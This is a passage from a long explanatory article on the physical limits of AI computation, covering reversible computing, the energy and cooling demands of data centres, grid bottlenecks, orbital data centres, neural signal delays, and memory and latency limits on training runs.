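which is about 175 times below the minimum that Cannell gives for semi-reliable wires at low voltage. His figures do match the wires on real chips, but spxtr attributes that to engineering constraints. The ordinary formula for charging a wire explains the match just as well. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk in support of Cannell's view, now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

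The argument about synapses doesn't depend on tiles, so it could still be right. But it takes the brain's design as given, so it shows at most that evolution built an efficient version of a slow analog network. Another design might need far fewer operations for the same thought. Another commenter adds that synaptic operations and floating-point operations aren't comparable at all. A chip can multiply millions of numbers a second on very little power, while a person may need minutes to multiply two.

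Cannell's argument about speed is stronger. If each signal takes a fixed amount of energy, a brain that runs 1,000 times faster needs 1,000 times the power, or about 10 kilowatts. The 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would take 100 kilowatts, as much as 43 Rubin chips use. Although that is a lot of power for something the size of a skull, it is very little for a data centre. A limit on intelligence per watt wouldn't prevent anyone from building a more intelligent machine that uses more power.

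### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could use less energy than that. Suppose a machine has two bits, a and b, and flips b whenever a is 1. No information is lost, because repeating the step restores b. A similar step with three bits flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of a and b, and because a and b haven't changed, the machine can undo the step by repeating it. Engineers can build any program from steps like these.

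A long reversible calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release all the heat the machine had avoided releasing. Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The machine runs the program, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns everything else to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps, plus enough memory to hold the intermediate results until the backward run clears them.

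The minimum heat therefore depends on a computation's input and output, not on the number of steps between them. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2019) shows that if a program turns an input x into an output y, the basic heat requirement is kT ln 2 times K(x|y), the length in bits of the shortest program that recovers x from y. Erasing a billion random bits releases a billion times the Landauer limit, but erasing the first billion digits of π could release almost no heat, because a short program can produce them again. A machine designed around one particular random string could also erase that string with little heat, but only because its design would already contain the string.

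A language model with 10 billion parameters performs about 20 billion operations for each token. If each operation erases ten bits, the model erases 200 billion bits per token. But choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces only about 17 bits, so nearly all of those erasures are in principle avoidable.

Reversible logic also needs circuits that don't waste energy as they switch. Charging a wire abruptly to voltage V loses ½CV² as heat. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t loses only about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance and RC is the time the wire naturally takes to charge. The loss is a fifth as large as with abrupt charging at t = 10RC, and a fiftieth as large at t = 100RC. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment that moved charge gradually through a resistor and lost much less than kT ln 2, as long as no information was erased.

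So the energy per operation falls in proportion to speed, but the same total output then takes more chips. At 2023 prices, replacing one H100 with two running at half speed would halve electricity use and save about $1,500 over five years, but the extra chip would cost $30,000. Reversible gates also need more circuitry than ordinary ones. Using more, slower chips would make much more sense if chips became cheap, or if electricity became so scarce that a company couldn't buy more at a reasonable price.

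The most prominent recent prototype is Ice River, a test chip built by the London startup Vaire. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip recovers energy from one operation and uses it in the next. The power supply that recovers the energy is on the chip itself. Kahn (2025) reported in May 2025 that Vaire said its components could halve the electricity many computations need. In tests that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a standard processor, according to TechRadar.

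Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the ratio of a conventional circuit's energy use to Ice River's, the capacitors saved 44% and the adder saved 29%, which agrees with TechRadar's figure for the adder. The difference suggests that adding useful logic reduces the savings.

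GPUs normally achieve a 30% saving in about 16 months, and Ice River runs much more slowly than an H100. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers, and that its second chip would focus on logic and competitive performance. Ice River shows that a chip made by an ordinary process can recover more energy than the recovery itself uses, but its energy use is still very far above the Landauer limit.

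### Energy per unit of intelligence

The Landauer limit is about bits, and a few researchers have tried to turn it into a limit on intelligence. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides the power a system uses by its score on a weighted set of tasks, a finite version of the Legg-Hutter score. The main theorem is

watts per unit of intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × τ).

- F is the overhead, meaning how many times more energy the hardware uses than the Landauer limit requires. For Rubin, at ten erasures per operation, it is about 2.3 million.
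- α is the most intelligence that the system can get from each irreversible operation.
- τ is the time the system runs for.

Perrier's proof depends mainly on the assumption that intelligence can't exceed α times the number of irreversible operations. Perrier's reason is that planning involves merging possible futures and overwriting memories, which are irreversible. But Bennett's method lets a computer do the same planning and then undo nearly all of it. The number of irreversible operations would fall sharply while the intelligence score stayed the same, so α can't be a fixed property of intelligence. Perrier gives no value for α and says it is unclear how far the approach generalises. Without a value, the theorem can't be used to calculate how many watts a superintelligence would need.

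Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, derive a numerical limit for a narrower quantity, the number of bits a system learns about its environment. A system can't learn more about its environment than it learns about its data, and earlier work had shown that learning about data produces a minimum amount of entropy. Together, these results mean a system can learn at most one bit about its environment per kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

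Takahashi and Hayashi prove that the ceiling holds only if the system reuses its memory and returns to a standard state after each cycle. Given a supply of blank memory, a machine can copy any number of bits by reversible steps while releasing arbitrarily little heat. Blanking that memory took energy, but the machine's own energy use doesn't include it. They also propose a separate measure for control, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, per joule. A system needs both learning and control to reach goals, and they note that learning a lot doesn't guarantee success.

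They describe the ceiling as a conceptual yardstick far beyond current hardware. For example, a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters can store at most 4 trillion bits. Even if every bit held something the model had learned, the minimum energy would be about 11 billionths of a joule. Training Grok 4 took more than 10²² times that much energy. Nearly all of it went to searching for good parameter values, for which the theorem sets no minimum.

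## Supplying power and removing heat

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, because chips don't store the energy or use it to move anything. A tiny amount leaves in other forms, such as light in optical fibres. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts of power therefore also needs cooling that can remove about 100 megawatts of heat.

The chips' heat is hard to turn back into power because its temperature is low. If it leaves in water at 320 kelvin (47 °C) and the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, the Carnot limit on an engine's efficiency is 1 − 300/320, so at most about 6% of the heat can become work. The warm water can heat nearby homes, but it can supply little of the power the chips need.

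### From the chip to the outside air

Nvidia's Rubin chip uses up to 2,300 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. A rack, which is a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator, can hold 72 of these chips, so the chips alone give off about 166 kilowatts. The amount of water needed to carry this away depends on how much the water may warm up. It takes 4,190 joules to warm a litre by one degree, so if the water warms by 10 °C, the rack needs

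166,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10) ≈ 4 litres per second.

Air absorbs roughly 1/3,500 as much heat as the same volume of water, so it would have to flow at about 14 cubic metres per second. Through the front of a rack, that would be a wind of about 40 km/h.

Server racks are quickly producing more heat. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. By then, one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency also compares the heat from an AI rack to that of 30 gas boilers, which is 600 to 750 kilowatts if a household boiler supplies 20 to 25 kilowatts. Cooling a 650-kilowatt rack would take either a hurricane-force wind of about 160 km/h or about 16 litres of water per second.

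The water then has to pass the heat to the air outside. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so a 100-megawatt site that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.6 million litres a day. Dry coolers blow air over sealed pipes and use almost no water, but they can't cool the water below the outdoor temperature, so they work worst on hot days.

Supplying the power is also harder at this density. A 650-kilowatt rack would need 13,000 amps at 50 volts but only about 800 amps at 800 volts, and the heat lost in a given cable rises with the square of the current. This helps explain why, as the IEA reports, AI data centres are moving to high-voltage direct current. The chips in a training run also tend to calculate and then wait for data together, so the load can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres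 to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, partly to smooth out these swings.

### Why stacked chips are hard to cool

Designers would like to stack processors because stacking shortens the distance data has to travel. But a block of circuits produces heat in proportion to its volume and can lose it only through its surface. A block twice as long, wide and high produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface, so twice as much heat has to pass through each square centimetre.

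Nvidia's H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat, mostly from a piece of silicon with an area of about 8 square centimetres. That is nearly 90 watts per square centimetre, about ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. If ten such chips were stacked and cooled only from the top, ten times as much heat would have to leave through the same area. In a stack of a little over 70 chips, the heat leaving each square centimetre of the top would match that from the surface of the Sun.

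The bottom of the stack would also be much hotter than the top. For a stack that produces heat evenly, the difference in temperature is

ΔT = q × h² ÷ (2k),

where q is the heat produced per cubic metre, h is the height of the stack and k is how well the material conducts heat. The height counts twice because a taller stack produces more heat and also has to move it further. Ten layers of pure silicon, each 0.05 millimetres thick and as hot-running as an H100, would have a difference of about 14 °C. A hundred layers would have a difference of about 1,400 °C, enough to melt the silicon. Real stacks do worse, since the insulating layers between chips conduct heat poorly.

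Manufacturers already stack memory chips, which give off much less heat than processors. To stack processors, they could run coolant through channels inside the stack, but the channels take up space and push the circuits apart again. They could instead reduce the energy used per operation. Chips that used a hundredth of the energy could be stacked a hundred deep with no more heat leaving through each square centimetre than from a single chip today. The brain can be densely wired in all three dimensions partly because it spreads its 20 watts through more than a litre of tissue, where blood carries off the heat.

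### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, facilities designed for AI account for about three quarters of the increase.

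| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity (terawatt-hours) | 485 | 1,000 |
| The same as average power (gigawatts) | 55 | 114 |
| World electricity (terawatt-hours) | 28,200 | 33,600 |
| Data centres' share | 1.7% | 3.0% |

Data centres would therefore cause just under a tenth of the growth in world electricity use over these five years. They also use much less power on average than their capacity, which was about 120 gigawatts in 2026. Operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

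Electricity use is a poor guide to how much work AI does. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But developers keep introducing tasks, such as long reasoning and work by AI agents, that can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. In 2025, electricity use rose by 50% at AI-focused data centres and by 17% at data centres as a whole.

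The largest training runs could run into a power limit within a few years. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run in 2030 will take about 1.6 × 10³⁰. Rubin, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 30% of its peak speed, performs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Suppose that better chips and shorter number formats make this ten times better by 2030. The run would still need

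1.6 × 10³⁰ ÷ (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ joules,

or about 85 terawatt-hours. Spread over 100 days, that is 35 gigawatts, nearly a third of the power that all the world's data centres would be using on average. No single company is likely to have that much to spend on one run. So unless efficiency improves much faster than this, training compute will probably have to grow more slowly before the end of the decade, even if investors are willing to keep paying.

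### Energy and connections

A data centre can run short of power because too little electricity is generated or because the electricity can't reach the site. The second problem is currently much more serious. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in 'new era' for energy, says IEA* (2026) reports that new solar panels alone will raise annual output by about 600 terawatt-hours each year until 2030. One year's new panels would produce more than the five-year increase in data-centre demand, although only in daylight and not necessarily where the data centres are.

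Grid connections are far scarcer. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects were stuck in connection queues in early 2026, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026). These include solar farms, batteries and data centres, so some projects that would supply electricity are in the same queues as those that would use it. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) notes that congested grids can limit output even when there is demand for electricity and a plant able to generate it.

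New power lines take longer to build than the renewable power plants and data centres they connect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as some very large data centres, while transmission works take three to five times as long. Shortages of grid capacity are also local. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data-centre capacity far exceeds the peak demand that the grid can currently support, though the IEA does not expect developers to build all of it.

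Some of the delay comes from rules and habits rather than missing cables. The IEA estimates that better grid equipment and more flexible connections could let operators connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects in the near term. A flexible connection might require a data centre to cut its power use for a few hours on days of peak demand. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) describes reforms that favour customers who accept such connections or bring their own power supply, but adds that waits in many places still last years.

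Many developers plan to avoid the queue by burning gas on site. Portfolio reports that in August 2026 they had plans for about 180 gigawatts of such plants in the United States, 11 in Canada and 4 elsewhere. Most of these plants may not be ready soon. In April, the IEA expected only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030. Gas turbines are scarce, and a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because it has to meet a changing load reliably on its own.

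Local opposition adds to the delay. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres that November.

The IEA also reports shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment, and expects them to last several years. Dettmers also expected memory to hold AI back, but because of physical limits, whereas the IEA describes a shortage of factories, which companies can fix by building more.

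These bottlenecks limit how fast data centres can grow but don't set a final size. They haven't stopped construction so far. The IEA follows 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their estimated capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 gigawatts in the two years to September 2026. The sites should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete.

### Growth on a planetary scale

If electricity use kept growing exponentially, the heat itself would eventually become a limit. For a quantity D that grows at a steady rate r, the time to reach a limit M is

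t = ln(M/D) ÷ r.

The time to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of its size, so the size matters little. A limit ten times higher adds only ln(10)/r, or about 2.3/r, to the time, while doubling the growth rate r halves the total time.

Suppose data centres use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 1.14 × 10¹¹ watts, and that this grows by 15% a year, close to the rate the IEA projects for this decade. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Data centres would reach 1% of that, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, after

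ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.14 × 10¹¹) ÷ ln(1.15) ≈ 66 years.

At 3% annual growth, the heat released would take about 314 years to reach 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That is about 2.4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, more than half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. At about 15% annual growth, going from 1% to 10% would take 16 years.

How much heat electricity use adds to the planet depends on the source. Coal, gas, nuclear fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels and wind turbines mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. Solar power can still add some heat, because a dark panel on pale desert absorbs sunlight that the sand would have reflected.

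In April 2026, Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin applied the same arithmetic to all human energy use, which they put at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The formulas are in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), and the Czech news site Volný lists the results:

| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
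|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 303 | 61 |
| All fuel on Earth, mostly deuterium for fusion | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion to other stars would have to exceed the speed of light | 1,343 | 237 |

The arithmetic is right, and it supports Nachtrieb and Smith's main point that even an enormous resource doesn't last long under fast exponential growth. The deuterium in the oceans holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. But nobody could burn it all at that pace, because waste heat would first bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. At 15% growth, Nachtrieb and Smith's formula predicts this would take 62 to 67 years, depending on the starting temperature, which is about 80 years before the deuterium would run out.

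The 15% column is also misleading because it applies the growth rate of data centres to all 633 exajoules of human energy use from the first year. Data centres used about 1.7 exajoules of electricity in 2025, less than 0.3% of that total. If data centres alone grew at that rate, they would need about 100 years, instead of 61, to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The growth also isn't guaranteed to last that long. In the 66-year example, data centres would eventually use about 60 times as much energy as all of humanity does now. Somebody would have to build and pay for the power stations, and buyers would have to want that much computation. The formula shows that 15% growth on Earth must stop within a century or so, but not what will stop it first. Smith's employer, Blue Origin, also has a stake in the conclusion that growth will have to move into space. A month before the paper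 appeared, the company had applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites.

### The 6.5-year countdown

A much more alarming forecast appears in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, by Zhu and Zhu (2026), which gives humanity less than 6.5 years before an "irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem". The calculation has three steps:

1. The Earth is about 0.3 °C below 1.5 °C of warming.
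2. Warming it by one degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 °C takes about 1.42 × 10²³.
3. The Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates. Dividing the second figure by the third gives 6.5 years.

None of these numbers depends on AI. The extra 2.19 × 10²² joules is sunlight, which the Earth retains mainly because greenhouse gases slow the escape of heat to space. Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat", but their equation for it includes only human waste heat, heat from AI and the savings AI might bring. All human energy use equals only 3% of the extra heat. Data centres in 2025 gave off about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, or one part in 12,500 of the extra heat. Adding that much every year would bring the deadline forward by four or five hours.

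In the paper's "accelerationist" scenario, heat from AI uses up the margin in 4 to 5 years. For that to happen in five years, AI would have to give off an average of 6.5 × 10²¹ joules a year, about ten times humanity's total annual energy use. No grid, turbine factory or fuel supply could come close to that. The paper describes AI's heat as "currently a minor factor".

The countdown is doubtful even as a climate forecast. Its figures imply warming of 0.46 °C per decade, but the measured rate in recent years is closer to 0.25 °C, and at that rate the margin would last about twelve years. Damage from warming grows with temperature, but 1.5 °C is a target that governments agreed on, and the calculation gives no reason to think that the whole ecosystem would collapse at that temperature.

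Carbon dioxide from the power stations is a more realistic concern than heat from the chips, because waste heat soon escapes to space, while much of the carbon dioxide will trap heat for centuries. The IEA expects emissions linked to data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total.

### Data centres in orbit

Satellites in a suitable orbit get almost continuous sunlight and need no grid connection, so several companies want to put data centres in space. Space is cold, but it is a poor place to cool anything. On Earth, air and water carry heat away, whereas in a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Each side of an ideal panel at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin, this is

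5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 460 watts per square metre.

A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need about 1.1 square kilometres of panel radiating from both sides. Real panels would need a larger area because they radiate less than ideal ones and absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. Saxena cites 13,000 square feet per megawatt, or about 1.2 square kilometres per gigawatt.

Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat they radiate rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 360 kelvin (87 °C), half a square kilometre would be enough for a gigawatt, but the chips would have to run even hotter than the radiators. The solar panels may be larger than the radiators. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it would cover about 2.5 square kilometres per gigawatt.

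Engineers can divide these areas among many small satellites. A satellite that uses 175 kilowatts needs only about 190 square metres of ideal radiator at 300 kelvin. Unlike a stack of chips, a swarm of small satellites has plenty of surface area for its volume, but its parts are much further apart.

The projects so far range from single test satellites to plans for a million:

- **Starcloud**, an American startup, put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. It plans satellites with powerful graphics chips and large solar panels.
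- **Google** announced Project Suncatcher the same month and launched an experimental satellite in October 2026, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The planned network would use Google's own AI chips.
- **Blue Origin** applied in March 2026 to launch its 51,600 satellites, under the name Sunrise.
- **SpaceX** applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites, in a project now called Starmind. In June it showed a 150-kilowatt design called AI1, whose economics Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) described as unproven.

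The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan on 25 November 2026. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* puts the average power each satellite would use for computing at 175 kilowatts. A million satellites would use 175 gigawatts, more than three times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. Six days after the approval, Nvidia announced a computer for these satellites, called Kyber Galaxy. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that it holds 72 Rubin chips in a third of the space they take up on the ground and can recover from errors caused by radiation.

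Launching a million satellites would take far more rockets than anyone has ever flown. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 a day to keep the number constant. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is aiming for 30 launches a day of its Starship rocket by 2030. At that rate, each launch would have to carry about 18 satellites. The company's record is 165 orbital launches in a year.

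Cost is the strongest objection to computing in orbit. At 2023 prices, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, or roughly $4,300 per kilowatt. A 175-kilowatt satellite would therefore save about $750,000 on electricity, which would have to cover the launch, solar panels and radiators. SpaceX would also avoid paying for land and a building, but it couldn't easily repair a broken satellite. Rick Ward of OrbitsEdge, a startup that makes small computers for satellites, told an industry event that computing in orbit costs far more today than on the ground. Orbit makes more sense for a company that can't get a power connection on Earth at a reasonable price than for one that only wants cheaper electricity. Computing in orbit also suits satellites that already collect images, since they can analyse them on board and send down only the results.

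Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject Starmind. The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to approve the satellites in stages as SpaceX showed that the system worked. The FCC dismissed the objections and said that commercial viability was outside its remit. It postponed deciding how SpaceX should dispose of satellites above 600 kilometres, where debris can stay in orbit for decades or longer.

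Zhu and Zhu want to move computing into orbit to keep its heat away from the Earth, but warn that each satellite must work long enough to offset the heat of its launch. That condition looks easy to meet. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. Eighteen 175-kilowatt satellites would give off that much heat in orbit in about six months. In Part II, however, they reject orbital data centres as too hard to cool and too energy-intensive to launch.

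Computing in orbit is unlikely to relieve the shortage of power on the ground this decade. SpaceX's licence requires a tenth of the satellites to be in place by November 2035. If the company only just meets that deadline, it will have 17.5 gigawatts of computing in space, about as much as the 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks had on Earth in September 2026.

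## Signal speed and the cost of moving data

Spreading a computer over a larger area makes it easier to power and cool, but signals then take longer to travel between its parts. Signals also take longer to cross the brains of large animals.

### Why bigger brains have longer delays

Nerve cells send signals as electrical pulses along thin fibres called axons. Fast axons carry a pulse at about 100 metres per second, which is three million times slower than light. Doubling an axon's width makes the pulse only about 40% faster but doubles the energy the axon uses, according to figures from the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian that the journalist Douglas Fox reports in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011).

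Suppose a brain became twice as long, wide and high. For signals to cross it in the same time as before, they would have to travel twice as fast, which by Balasubramanian's rule takes axons four times as thick. Each axon would also be twice as long, so it would use eight times the energy and take up

4² × 2 = 32 times the space,

in a brain with only eight times the volume. Real brains compromise. Their axons thicken as they get bigger, but not enough to keep the delays constant. Even so, white matter, which consists of axons, grows faster than the grey matter that contains the cell bodies. An elephant's brain is about five million times larger than a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it.

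Bigger brains also use fewer long connections. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that these brains group neurons with similar functions into tightly connected modules, with few links between modules. Changizi thinks this division into specialised areas is mostly a way of coping with size, though biologists used to treat it as a sign of intelligence.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, describes a 2014 survey of 41 mammal species by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates most neurons stay small as brain size increases. The human brain fits 86 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms.

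But axons can't keep shrinking. They make their pulses with valves called ion channels, which heat can open at random. One channel opening by accident makes no difference in a thick axon, which has many of them, but it can set off a false pulse in a very thin one. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

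Balasubramanian thinks adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns, and Laughlin also expects this rather than a hard limit. Some evidence suggests that signal delays matter for thinking. In 2014, Emiliano Santarnecchi found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and a 2009 study of 29 people found a similar link with working memory. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from a small sample, so they don't show that shorter paths make people more intelligent.

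Brains are limited to axons, but engineers can use optical fibre, in which signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A machine could therefore be two million times wider than a brain and have the same delays. But its parts also work much faster than neurons, so they could do more operations in the time lost to each delay.

### Fetching a number costs more than using it

A chip running at 2 gigahertz completes a cycle in half a nanosecond, and light travels 15 centimetres in that time. For the chip to request a number and get it back within one cycle, the number must be stored within 7.5 centimetres. Real delays are much longer. A message between two servers over InfiniBand, a common network in AI data centres, takes about a microsecond, or 2,000 cycles. Light would cover 300 metres in a microsecond, so for neighbouring servers nearly all the delay comes from handling the message.

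Moving data also takes energy. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists the energy used by common operations on chips made with a 7-nanometre process. Its memory figures are for 64 bits, so the table shows a quarter of each, which is the energy for one 16-bit number. A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules.

| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with multiplying |
|---|---|---|
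| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 0.21 | 1 |
| Fetch one from a small memory on the chip | 1.9 | 9 |
| Fetch one from high-bandwidth memory next to the chip | 88 | 420 |
| Fetch one from ordinary memory | 325 | 1,500 |

Both memory and arithmetic have become more energy-efficient. *RPU* (2026), a design for a chip that runs reasoning models, gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a recent high-bandwidth memory, or 55 picojoules for a 16-bit number. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), Nvidia's B200 uses 0.44 picojoules per 16-bit operation, counting the power of the whole board. Fetching one number therefore takes as much energy as about 125 operations. Much of that energy depends on how far the data travels. By *RPU*'s estimate, moving a bit one millimetre inside the memory takes 0.2 picojoules, so moving a 16-bit number that far uses as much energy as 15 of the multiplications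 in the table.

Memory can use a large share of a chip's power. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that in measurements of three Nvidia H200 chips, memory drew up to 248 watts per chip, about 35% of the 700-watt budget.

Dettmers based his forecast of a hardware ceiling on this imbalance, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) partly supports him. Between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations of chips, the energy for arithmetic fell about threefold, while a 64-bit fetch from ordinary memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. However, HBM3e memory, which is stacked right beside the processor, uses about 220 picojoules for the same fetch, a sixth as much.

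The other remedy is to use each number many times after fetching it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that an H100 can do 299 multiplications (each with an addition) in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Neural networks can reuse numbers this much because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, but the chip only has to move 3n² numbers, two grids in and one out. That is n/3 multiplications for each number moved. With one byte per number, the H100's arithmetic takes as long as moving the data when n is about 900. With smaller matrices, the arithmetic circuits spend part of the time waiting for data.

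A model that is answering one user has less opportunity to reuse numbers, so memory determines how fast it can think. If it has to read everything in memory to produce each token, the shortest possible time per token is the memory's size divided by its bandwidth. For an H100 with 80 gigabytes, that is

80 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.024 seconds,

or about 42 tokens a second. RPU proposes much smaller memories, each of which a processor could read from end to end in 2.9 milliseconds. That would allow about 340 tokens a second and use 2.4 times less energy per bit than HBM3e, at 1.81 times the price per gigabyte. A large model would need a great many of these small memories, and their processors would have to communicate with each other.

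### How chips share a training run

The largest models don't fit on one chip, and training them on one would take far too long anyway. Developers divide the work in four ways, usually all at once:

- **Data parallelism.** Each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. The groups then average the adjustments they have worked out.
- **Tensor parallelism.** Several chips split the matrices within each layer of the model, and exchange partial results at every layer.
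- **Pipeline parallelism.** Different chips hold different layers, and each passes its results to the next.
- **Expert parallelism.** Some models have many specialised parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts.

Tensor and expert parallelism need frequent exchanges over fast links, so Nvidia recommends data and pipeline parallelism for connecting separate data centres.

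Training has to wait for communication because each step starts from the parameters that the last step produced. In the earlier example with a single parameter, the first step moved w from 1 to 1.8, and calculating the second step required the 1.8. With data parallelism, no group can calculate the new parameters until it has received the adjustments from all the others. *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for training over the internet, describes chips in an ordinary run as advancing "in lockstep", so one slow connection can hold up thousands of them.

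Pipelines add their own delay. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers, the last group is idle until the first seven have finished. Cutting the batch (the text processed in one step) into m pieces and sending them through one after another reduces the share of time spent idle to 7 ÷ (7 + m), which is 47% with eight pieces and 10% with 64. Newer schedules can fill nearly all of the idle time with calculations that no other group is waiting for.

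Adding chips makes the problem worse because each one gets a smaller piece of each matrix, so it does fewer multiplications for every number it receives. Some of those numbers also travel over slower links. *Pier* (2025) gives 900 gigabytes to 1.8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's connections within a server, but only 50 to 100 gigabytes per second for the InfiniBand network between servers.

### The 2024 estimate of the largest possible run

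Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month training run could get before these delays became serious, and found two thresholds for H100 chips and 2024 methods.

Bandwidth begins to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At that scale, chips spend so much time waiting for data that each runs at less than 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. A developer can still train a larger model by buying more chips, but each chip contributes less.

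At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency makes a larger run impossible with any number of chips. The calculation is short:

1. A matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results take at least 9 microseconds, however little work each chip has.
2. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of these in sequence for each training step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
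4. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the total is about 2.2 × 10³¹.

The first threshold is 40 times the compute of Grok 4, and the second is about 45,000 times. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs will reach the first in late 2027 and the second in early 2032. Electricity and money will probably limit training before latency does. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 chip rental prices.

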